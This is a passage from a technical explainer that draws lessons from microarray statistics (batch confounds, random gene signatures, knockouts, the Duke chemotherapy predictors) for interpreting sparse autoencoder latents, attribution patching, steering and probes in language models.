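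Collections of text can differ much as microarray measurements made on different days do. Researchers often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and the two sets of prompts may also differ in length, format or template. Length alone can create a difference if researchers count a text as positive whenever a latent is active anywhere in it, because a longer text gives the latent more chances to be active.

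Correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove such differences, because they aren't due to chance, and more text only makes them more significant. A balanced design helps. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless prompts use template A, and the rest use template B. A latent that responds only to template A is active on 90 percent of the harmful prompts and 10 percent of the harmless ones, so it looks like an excellent detector of harm. But within template A it is active on every prompt, harmful or harmless, and within template B on none, so the difference disappears. If all the harmful prompts had used template A and all the harmless ones template B, this check would have been impossible, and the researcher would have to write new prompts.

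### Random gene signatures

Sometimes the misleading factor is biological and affects so many genes that almost any set of them will reflect it. A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined activity is used as a marker. Hundreds of cancer studies derived a signature of some process in cells or animals, showed that it predicted how long patients survived, and concluded that the process matters in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning on data from 295 breast cancer patients.

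"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" first tested signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer, including one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both predicted breast cancer survival. Of 1,890 signatures from a public catalogue, 67 percent were significantly associated with survival at the 0.05 level. Replacing each signature with randomly chosen genes raised the figure to 77 percent. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random sets of the same size, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

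Cell division explains this, because faster-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous and dividing cells change the activity of a great many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from healthy tissue and found that 58 percent of the genes on the array were correlated with it in the tumours, so a random set of a hundred genes will almost certainly include dozens of them. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature didn't solve the problem, because many other genes are also correlated with the index. Adjusting all the data for the index removed most of the signatures' predictive power.

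The associations are real, so controlling the FDR doesn't help. Even after correction for multiple testing, 17 percent of individual genes were associated with survival. The mistake is to test whether a signature's association with survival differs from zero. A researcher who wants to show that a particular process matters should test whether its signature predicts survival better than random genes do.

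*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends one such signature against this criticism. It objects that the unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects, that Venet and colleagues accepted an association in either direction, and that they tested these signatures on only one group of patients. The objection about direction is fair, because a real theory predicts the direction of the association. Testing more patients helps less, because their tumours also divide at different speeds, so a signature that merely tracks cell division will predict outcome there too. In a second group of patients, Venet and colleagues found that about half of the catalogue's signatures were significant.

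Random signatures don't do this well in every disease, so researchers have to measure their performance each time. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* generated more than 5 million random signatures for pancreatic cancer. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those were significant in a fourth.

The same test is easy to run on latents. If 50 latents together separate deceptive from honest answers with 90 percent accuracy, the researcher can draw a thousand random sets of 50 latents that are active about as often and measure how accurately each set separates the same answers. Random sets may also do well if deceptive answers are longer or more hesitant, because many latents could reflect that.

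### SAEs on random networks

Labels for latents need a baseline too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random parameters. The random models have learned nothing about language, so their latents can't reflect learned concepts.

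They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then showed it passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the description. In the larger models, the descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. This is probably because latents for single words are easy to describe, as with the untrained GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control in which the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network couldn't recognise repeated words. In the smallest models, the trained network had a clear advantage.

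A simple measure does reveal a difference. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *i*. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract things. In random networks it generally stayed lower. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a latent that fires on unrelated words also scores highly. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks. The results do show that a high average label score is poor evidence of such features.

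*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used artificial data to show how many features SAEs miss, also reports an experiment that kept the trained network, Google's Gemma 2 2B, but made part of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a looser version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

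The looser version came close to an ordinary SAE. Its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and in a similar pair of SAEs it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent. But the restriction is weaker than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v

where *r* is the random start and *v* is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose *v* freely, so every latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. This version has therefore learned a good deal. The version with fully fixed directions is a better test of randomness, and it explained only 58 percent of the variance.

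Even the fully fixed version did well in one test, though. The researchers picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measured how accurately it classified texts. At one setting, an ordinary SAE and the fixed version both scored 0.70. The researchers attributed this to the number of latents, since some out of more than 70,000 will line up with almost any concept. A study that reports finding "the latent for" a concept should therefore also report the score of the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size.

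### Testing groups of genes

Testing one gene at a time can also miss a change that is small in each gene but shared by many. Suppose 25 genes that work together each rise by one standard error. None of these rises is close to significant alone. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average rise is a fifth as large, so the average is five standard errors from zero.

Genes that work together usually vary together even when nothing has changed. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is

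√((1 + 24 × 0.2) / 25) ≈ 0.48

times that of one gene, and the average is only about two standard errors from zero. This is why a good test of a group shuffles the samples, which keeps the correlations between genes, instead of drawing random genes.

Gene set enrichment analysis, which biologists adopted in the mid-2000s, tests whether a group of genes is concentrated near the top of a ranked list. The researcher ranks all the genes by how much they differ between two conditions, then goes down the list keeping a running total that rises at each gene in the group and falls at every other gene. If the group's genes are concentrated near the top, the total climbs high before it returns to zero. The researcher then shuffles the samples between the two conditions, repeats the calculation many times, and sees how often the total climbs as high by chance.

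A simpler method counts how many genes a list shares with a known group. Suppose a list of 20 genes comes from a total of 5,000, and a catalogue assigns 100 of the 5,000 to cell division. A random list would contain 0.4 cell-division genes on average, and the chance of four or more is below one in a thousand. The Geneformer study applied this kind of test to its latents. For each latent, it compared the 20 genes with the highest average activation against groups from five biological databases, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent.

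This gave the 43,241 latents with at least one significant link, about 52 percent of the total. The share was highest in the first two layers (57 to 59 percent), fell to its lowest in the middle layers (45 percent), and rose to about 56 percent before the end. In scGPT, a single-cell model with a different design, the share was 31 percent. The Geneformer latents had 336,067 links in total, so at an FDR of 5 percent up to about 16,800 of them could be false. Real links tend to cluster on the same latents, while false ones are more likely to be scattered, so well over 5 percent of the linked latents could have no real link.

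The study also found that 95 to 98.5 percent of the latents without links belonged to clusters of latents that are active together and include some with links. This offers little reassurance, because each layer had only 6 to 12 clusters, which covered almost all its latents. As the study acknowledges, nearly any latent would have been in one.

Its most interesting test used 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. It checked whether the latents that responded when a laboratory suppressed a factor corresponded to the genes that factor is known to control. They did for only three factors. If each factor had a 5 percent chance of passing by accident, two or three would pass anyway. After the SAE was retrained on cells from more tissues, five factors passed, but none of them were among the first three, which also looks like chance.

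The study concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. That may be right, but the evidence for it is a lack of significant results, and the test may have been too weak to find more. On average, only two or three latents responded to each suppressed gene, and the database lists only a fraction of the genes that each factor controls.

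### The missing catalogue

Geneformer is an unusual case because its tokens are genes, which biologists had already sorted into groups through decades of other experiments. Those groups don't depend on Geneformer or the SAE, so a match between a group and a latent is real evidence. Such a match is probably harder to get by chance than a good label score. We wouldn't expect a random network to group genes by function, although genes that often occur in the same cells might still end up in the same latent.

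Language models have no such catalogue. A researcher can group latents that are often active together or that have similar labels, but both groupings come from the readings themselves. If a language model labels some latents "deception" because they are active on deceptive texts, then finding that they rise together on the same texts adds no new information. Dictionaries and thesauruses are independent of the network, but they classify words, and the most useful latents often don't correspond to a word.

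The researcher can avoid this circularity by forming the groups on one collection of texts, fixing them, and testing them on another collection with a different source and format. Another option is to use trained probes, because people choose their concepts and check their examples without looking at the network. Groups of latents would still apply to only one dictionary, since another SAE trained on the same network may not contain the same latents. By contrast, a biologist who buys a new kind of array can keep using the old catalogue, because the genes are the same.

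## From a difference in readings to a cause

A difference that isn't due to chance or a badly chosen reference still doesn't show what caused what. If a gene is more active in tumours than in healthy tissue, it may be driving their growth. The tumour may instead have switched the gene on, or both may follow from something else, such as the rapid cell division that made random gene signatures look so good. The same question applies to a latent that is active whenever a model answers wrongly. Answering it requires altering the gene or the latent and checking whether the tumour's growth or the model's answers change.

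### Measuring the same RNA again

Biologists usually began with a more modest check. They remeasured a few genes from the array's list by real-time PCR, which copies a chosen sequence repeatedly and records how soon the copies become detectable. *Molecular portrait of cisplatin induced response in human testis cancer cell lines*, a typical example, retested eight genes in the same RNA that had gone on the array, and all eight had changed in the same direction as on the array.

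Microarrays measure the direction of a change more reliably than its size. In *Microarray analysis of the in vivo sequence preferences*, PCR ranked three yeast genes in the same order as the array but showed larger changes, possibly because the array's signal had levelled off. *Microarray Analysis of the Effect of Streptococcus equi subsp. zooepidemicus M-Like Protein* reports that all 12 retested genes changed in the same direction by both methods, although one gene's logarithmic change was 1.02 on the array and 4.12 by PCR.

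If a second method agrees with the array on the same RNA, that shows the array read the RNA correctly, but not that the change would occur again. *A rapid genome-wide response to Drosophila melanogaster social interactions* tested both in male fruit flies. In the original RNA, PCR agreed with the array on the direction of every change. In fresh samples, all four increases chosen for checking appeared again, but five of the nine genes whose expression had fallen showed no decrease, including one that had dropped almost eightfold on the array.

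A change that recurs may still be a consequence rather than a cause. PCR can't rule this out because it only measures gene expression.

### Deleting the gene

To test whether a gene matters, biologists delete it (a knockout) or reduce its activity (a knockdown). *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) described a collection of yeast strains that each lacked one gene. The collection covered 5,916 genes, about 96 percent of the total. Each strain carried two short DNA sequences as its barcode.

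The researchers grew the strains that could survive without their deleted gene together in one flask. A strain that had lost a useful gene grew more slowly, so its barcode became rarer. An array of matching DNA strands measured all the barcodes at once, which let researchers test thousands of knockouts in one experiment, but they first had to build every strain.

They then compared the genes that yeast needs in a given condition with the genes whose activity rises in it, and found very little overlap. Of the genes whose activity rose significantly in galactose, a sugar, fewer than 7 percent were also needed for the best growth there. The figure was 3.0 percent in alkaline conditions, 0.88 percent in salt and 0.34 percent in sorbitol. Many genes that the yeast needed showed no change in activity.

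*Transcriptional response of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to DNA-damaging agents* (Birrell, Brown and colleagues, 2002) found the same for radiation and three other treatments that damage DNA. Half an hour after a dose of ionising radiation, 689 genes had at least doubled their activity. They included 12 of the 100 genes that mattered most for survival, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the cell already has enough repair enzymes without making more. According to the review *From beer to breadboards*, many later studies have supported the lack of correlation.

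These results don't prove that the rises were useless. Yeast has many duplicated genes, so one copy may compensate for the loss of another. Deletion also removes a gene's product altogether, while undoing a rise would only return the product to its earlier level. A claim that a gene "matters" is therefore incomplete without the change made to the gene and the outcome measured.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

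Researchers can change a latent in several ways. Ablation sets its value to zero or to a reference average, steering adds a multiple of its direction to the activation, and patching copies its value from another prompt. In the toy example from the first section, the activation (3, 4, 1) had one active latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 5. Setting that value to zero adds (−3, −4, 0) to the activation and leaves (0, 0, 1). The last entry, which the SAE had failed to reconstruct, stays the same, so the test doesn't mix the latent's effect with the SAE's errors.

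Guo, Li and Chen point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) that researchers usually find latents by observation and then use them for interventions. They ask whether researchers can reliably infer anything about the interventions from the observations.

They define the intervention attribution as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

H is the network's activation on a prompt, and F(H) is a number that describes the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. Δ(H) is the edit, meaning whatever the intervention adds to the activation. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. The formula takes the dot product of the edit and the gradient on each prompt and averages the results over prompts. If the gradient in the toy example is (0.1, −0.2, 0.3), the attribution of the ablation on that prompt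 is

(−3)(0.1) + (−4)(−0.2) + (0)(0.3) = 0.5

so removing the latent should raise the output by about 0.5.

### Why natural prompts aren't enough

Suppose that activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ equals 1 on every natural prompt. Three networks could compute their output as

F = x₁, F = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 1) or F = x₁ − 5(x₂ − 1)

All three networks give the same output on every natural prompt. But if a researcher adds 1 to x₂, the output stays the same in the first network, rises by 5 in the second and falls by 5 in the third. No correlation, significance test or probe could predict these differences from natural prompts, because the three networks produce identical data on those prompts.

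Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit lies even partly outside the directions in which the prompts' activations differ, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The only way to narrow this down is to rule out some of the possible functions in advance. In their experiments, they compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten directions, so more than 99.9 percent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside them. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this figure reflects the limits of their data and not necessarily those of natural text as a whole.

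Biologists have a similar problem with a gene whose activity never varies between samples. But a researcher who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient instead of inferring it from examples.

### Three reasons why a probe gets it wrong

Even when prompts do vary in the right direction, a probe can make a poor prediction. The probes in this comparison are linear regressions that predict the output from a latent's score (the dot product of its direction with the activation) at the prompt's last token. The slope β times the average change in the score gives the probe-implied change, ρ. Guo and colleagues show that its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

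ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, arises when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the activation is a single number, −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is its cube. The probe fits a line through the two points, which has a slope of 1, so it predicts that an edit adding 1 to the activation will change the output by 1. The attribution for the same edit is 3, because it uses the curve's slope, which is 3 at both points.

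The omitted-variable term, c, arises when the probe reads something that occurs with the cause but isn't the cause. For example, if the activation's two entries are always equal and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first entry has a slope of 1 even though editing that entry doesn't change the output. In practice, this term also covers latents active only on earlier tokens. A probe that reads the last token predicts no change from ablating such a latent, whatever its real effect.

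The edit–gradient covariance, e, arises when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. Suppose that a latent's value is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is a quarter of its square. Ablation changes the value by 0 or −2, and the output's slope is 0 or 1 respectively, so the attribution is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, ½, gives −½. Rarely active latents are prone to this, because ablating them has no effect on most prompts and a large effect on a few. Steering avoids the problem by making the same edit every time.

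### Testing the predictions

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages and birthplaces, giving opposites, and doing simple sums. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using a feature-importance score and a limit on the FDR, and tested the predictions on another 1,755.

They first steered the model by very small steps, using the latents with the largest probe slopes. The attribution was closer than the probe to the real effect in all 380 cases, and the slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution's success here mostly confirms that the calculation is right, since a gradient is by definition the response to a tiny step. Ablating one latent at a time is a harder test:

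| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task. The signs cover only ablations that had some effect.

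The probes appear to do worse than chance because a prediction of no change counts as a miss, and they predict no change whenever the latent is inactive on the last token. The researchers' counts imply that the probe's and the attribution's signs matched about two-thirds of the time when both values were non-negligible. Probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt are a fairer comparison. They almost never missed an edit entirely, but they still overstated its effect, and their sign disagreed with the attribution's in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

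One example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Latent 102779 had the highest importance score of the 39 latents selected for this task, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating latent 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised the probability to 0.403, so this latent had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for the two latents, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

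Ablating the top-ranked latent moved the activation four times as far as ablating the other latent, but in a direction that barely affected the output. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better.

Their comparison of whole sets is better evidence. They used several methods to choose sets of up to ten latents per task, ablated each set on new prompts, and measured how much the answer's log-probability changed. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than those chosen by the importance score in 23 of the 28, but their average effect was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between these two methods could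 be due to the choice of tasks. A larger effect isn't always more useful, since someone who wants to remove a single unwanted behavior may prefer a latent that changes little else.

### Every latent in one backward pass

Neel Nanda described the method for computing these attributions, attribution patching, in 2023. The researcher runs the prompt and then makes a backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how each parameter affects the error. It gives the gradient at every token, at roughly twice the cost of running the prompt. The estimated effect of ablating latent *j* at one token is then

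−z_j (d_j · ∇F)

where z_j is the latent's value and d_j is its direction. The dot products for all 131,072 latents of a large dictionary fit into one matrix multiplication, like the readings themselves.

Biology has no equivalent to this, since the yeast researchers could compare thousands of knockouts in one flask but had to make each deletion physically, and each cell lacked only one gene. A network consists of equations that can be used to calculate the effect of small changes, but nobody has equations for how a yeast cell's growth would respond to a small change in every gene. Someone studying a network can also restore a latent immediately after ablating it and test the same prompt with and without the edit, whereas a biologist has to compare different cells.

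A backward pass saves fewer runs than the size of the dictionary suggests, because ablating an inactive latent does nothing. A ten-token prompt with 64 active latents per token has at most 640 to test one by one, though that is still hundreds of runs per prompt. Each backward pass covers only one output, so a researcher needs another pass to see how the latents affect a different answer.

### When the estimate fails

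The attribution is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the gradient stays constant throughout the edit. In the example with values of 0 and 2, ablation changes the output by 0 or −1, an average of −½. The attribution of −1 is twice as large, while the probe's prediction happens to be exactly right because its line passes through the point where the ablation ends. An estimate can therefore match the gradient well and still be wrong about the real effect.

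This weakness is clearer with large steering edits. When Guo and colleagues moved the activation by as much as a latent's highest observed value, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95 percent of cases or more. At five times that distance, the real effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 65 to 74 percent of cases. The ranking of latents became less accurate at smaller steps. Attribution identified the latent with the strongest response in all 28 combinations for small steps, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in 5 at five times that. Random choice would identify it in about 3.

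Errors also build up when several latents change together. For a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely. Ablating either set made it less likely, although when the researchers checked the effects of ablating single latents on that prompt, they were close to the predictions.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. For the latent with a value of 2, the first-order estimate is −2 and the second-order term adds 1, giving the correct total of −1. Real networks are more complicated than a square, so it is safest to use attribution to pick candidates and then actually intervene on them.

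Intervening on a latent can also mislead. If two latents always occur together in real text, ablating only one produces an activation that no real text would produce. The later layers never learned to handle such an activation, so a change in the output may reflect this disruption rather than the latent's normal role. Replacing the latent's value with its average often disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, but it can also produce unnatural combinations, because it makes the latent slightly active on prompts where it would otherwise be inactive.

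### Latents that read and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a simpler way to choose latents for steering. They apply the logit lens to a latent's direction to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they steer the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

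In two Gemma 2 models, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, and latents in late layers had high output scores. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A researcher who labelled latents only by the text that activates them would probably have steered with the wrong one.

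Arad and colleagues then tested the filter on AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE's result from the published 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at a later one. Their own run without the filter had already reached 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for a gain of about 86 percent at the earlier layer and 21 percent at the later one, rather than the two- to threefold improvement they describe. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

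Later work also found that the latents with the highest statistical scores aren't the best ones for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests adding latents whose directions resemble a trained probe's, because a concept may be split across several latents.

A latent can also contribute to a probe's reading without affecting the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which latents produced a probe's score and which produced the model's next token, using an SAE-like model that reconstructs the output of each block of neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latents that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the average score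 at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's latents changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

Some of this separation follows from the method, because Palit and colleagues left out the latents that contributed to both. They also looked at only one token, and a representation of toxicity might influence the model's output several sentences later. Still, a network given a harassment report that quotes a toxic message can represent the toxicity and continue with a harmless word. A probe that detects the toxicity is correct, even though ablating the latents behind its score doesn't change that word.

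## From a profile of thousands to a small panel that decides

A diagnostic test can use any gene whose activity reliably differs between two diseases, whether or not the gene helps cause either of them. Microarrays entered medicine on this basis. Researchers measured thousands of genes in patients with a known diagnosis or outcome, kept the most informative ones, and used them to classify new patients.

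### Fifty genes for two leukaemias

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) need different drugs, and patients who get the wrong drugs are much less likely to be cured. In the late 1990s no single test could tell the two apart, so a specialist had to combine the results of several tests, each from a separate laboratory. In 1999, Golub, Slonim and colleagues showed in *Molecular Classification of Cancer* that a microarray could distinguish the two leukaemias.

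They measured 6,817 genes in bone marrow from 38 patients, 27 with ALL and 11 with AML. About 1,100 genes followed the type of leukaemia more closely than chance would explain, and the researchers kept the 50 that followed it best. Each of the 50 then votes on a new sample. Suppose a gene averages 10 in AML and 4 in ALL. The midpoint is 7, so a reading of 9 is a vote of 2 for AML, which the method multiplies by a weight for how well the gene separates the types. The winner is the type with the larger total, and the margin is

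prediction strength = (V_win − V_lose) / (V_win + V_lose)

With totals of 6 and 2, the prediction strength is 0.5. With totals of 5 and 3, it is 0.25, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.3, so the method gives no answer.

The method gave an answer for 29 of 34 new samples, and all 29 answers were right. The test was demanding because some of the samples came from blood instead of bone marrow, and from laboratories that prepared them differently. But it was also small, so a method with a true error rate of 10 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 29 right.

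Lists of 10 to 200 genes did as well as the list of 50, because almost any reasonable selection from the 1,100 informative genes would work. Golub and colleagues also tried to predict which of 15 adults with AML would respond to chemotherapy, but found no reliable set of genes.

### Seventy genes for breast cancer

Doctors most want a prediction of this second kind for breast cancer. Many patients stay well after surgery, and a test that identified them could spare them chemotherapy. In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues published a signature for this purpose. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2007) describes how they compared tumours from 34 patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs within five years with those from 44 patients whose cancer had not. They kept the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome and tested the resulting rule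 on 19 more patients.

Michiels and colleagues tested whether a different choice of patients would have led to the same genes. They repeatedly drew 78 of the 97 patients at random and listed the 50 genes most correlated with outcome in each draw. After 500 draws, 564 different genes had made the list at least once, compared with 50 for a perfectly stable method. Only 14 of the 70 published genes were on more than half of the lists, along with 10 genes that weren't in the published signature.

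The instability is greater than it may seem, because the draws overlapped heavily. Two random draws of 78 patients from 97 have about 78²/97, or 63, patients in common, so replacing about a fifth of the patients changed much of the list. This happens because many genes are about equally correlated with the outcome, and chance differences between the draws determine which ones rank highest. A researcher's selection of SAE latents for a task is probably unstable in the same way whenever many latents are about equally informative, even if the dictionary stays fixed.

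In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (2005), the same three researchers applied this kind of resampling to the seven largest studies that tried to predict cancer outcome from microarrays. In five of the seven, the signatures classified patients no better than chance. Part of the problem was that the studies had too few patients. Michiels and colleagues cite a calculation for an array of 20,000 genes, of which 200 really differ twofold between two groups. With five patients per group, 182 of the 200 top-ranked genes would be false positives. Reducing that share to 5 percent would take 56 patients per group.

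An unstable list of genes can still have some predictive value, since interchangeable genes carry the same information. In 180 patients from a later series who weren't in the original study, the 70-gene signature classed 93 percent of those who relapsed as high risk (its sensitivity). But it also classed 47 percent of those who didn't relapse as high risk, which gives a specificity of only 53 percent. Another group found a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 42 percent in 307 patients.

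To make the signature practical for hospitals, its developers put the genes on a small custom array. *Converting a breast cancer microarray signature into a high-throughput diagnostic test* compared this array with the original measurements in 145 patients without cancer in their lymph nodes. Women with a poor profile on the new array developed distant metastases at 5.6 times the rate of women with a good profile, close to the original figure of 5.5. This shows that the small array measures the signature correctly. It adds little independent evidence for the signature, because the patients came from a group that overlapped with the original study, according to Michiels and colleagues. Of the 151 women in that group without affected lymph nodes, 61 had been in the original study.

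Doctors could already estimate the risk from factors such as the patient's age and the tumour's grade, which describes how abnormal its cells look. When researchers added the signature to these factors, the prediction improved moderately, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Venet and colleagues later showed that random sets of genes also predict breast cancer outcome. A signature therefore has to predict outcome better than both random sets and the information doctors already have.

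### The Duke predictors

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University proposed a method for choosing chemotherapy drugs. The United States government publishes data on how a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines responds to each drug. The Duke researchers picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines for a drug, found the genes that differed most between them, and used those genes to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond. By 2009 other papers had cited the work 212 times, and clinical trials were using its predictors to assign patients to drugs.

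Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results so that their colleagues could use the method. The published descriptions were too vague to follow, so they worked out from the data what the Duke researchers must have done. They describe what they found in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009).

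For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke researchers had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" in the training data. One cell line in the "sensitive" group was named for its resistance to the drug. The test data supposedly covered 122 patients, but only 84 of the samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. After Baggerly and Coombes raised the problem, a corrected file with 95 samples replaced the old one. Only 80 of these were distinct, and six of the 80 were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

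For the drug cisplatin, the published gene names were off by one row, so the list gave the neighbour of each gene the software had selected. Shifting the list by one row recovered 41 of the 45 entries. The other four came from somewhere else, and two of them weren't on the array the researchers had used. Yet these four included the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the Duke researchers had cited as evidence that the signature made biological sense, since cisplatin works by damaging DNA.

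The errors are harder to spot in the predictions for combinations of drugs. Baggerly and Coombes found that the researchers had used three different rules to combine the predictions for single drugs. One rule added the four drugs' probabilities of success and subtracted their product. If each probability is 0.5, this gives

0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.0625 ≈ 1.94

which can't be a probability. If the drugs worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. The laboratory had also run the arrays for one treatment on different dates and a different scanner from those for the other, so nobody could separate the effect of the treatment from that of the equipment.

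The best of these predictions had a reported AUC of 0.943. AUC is another name for AUROC, the measure that Bakker and Louizos used for their probes. Suppose two patients who responded to a drug have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who didn't have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each responder with each non-responder gives four pairs. The responder scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. When Baggerly and Coombes recalculated the scores as closely as they could from the published information, they got an AUC of 0.348, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

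Swapping the labels in both the training and the test data doesn't change a predictor's AUC, but the predictor then recommends the drug to the patients it won't help. Somebody would notice if only the test labels were swapped, because an AUC of 0.75 would become 0.25. When the labels are swapped in both, somebody has to compare them with their original source to find the mistake.

A researcher working with latents could make the same mistakes. Latents have numbers instead of names, and some software counts from 0 and some from 1. An error of one would give every latent its neighbour's label, and with thousands of labels, a few would probably still seem to fit the hypothesis. An easy safeguard is to run a few texts with an obvious answer, such as a page of French, and check that the latents with matching labels respond.

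### Latents against a probe trained for the task

Just as microarray researchers chose the 50 best genes from an array of thousands, a researcher studying a network can pick the most informative latents from a dictionary and combine them into a classifier. The researcher can also skip the dictionary and train a probe on the activations themselves. Microarray researchers had no such option, since they could read the sample only through the array. For networks the dictionary is an extra step, so it needs to offer some advantage over a direct probe.

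In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at each text's last token.

To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, then fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared it with five standard methods that use the activation directly, from ordinary linear probes to small neural networks.

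With so many methods, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who tries every method in a "quiver" on validation examples and uses the winner. They measured the winner's AUC on separate test examples, with and without SAE probes in the quiver. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the AUC.

With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe scored best in the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, since a short list of meaningful latents leaves less room for fitting noise. But SAE probes had no meaningful advantage with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up only 5 percent of the examples. When the researchers mislabeled up to half of the training examples,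 an ordinary linear probe did better than an SAE probe on average.

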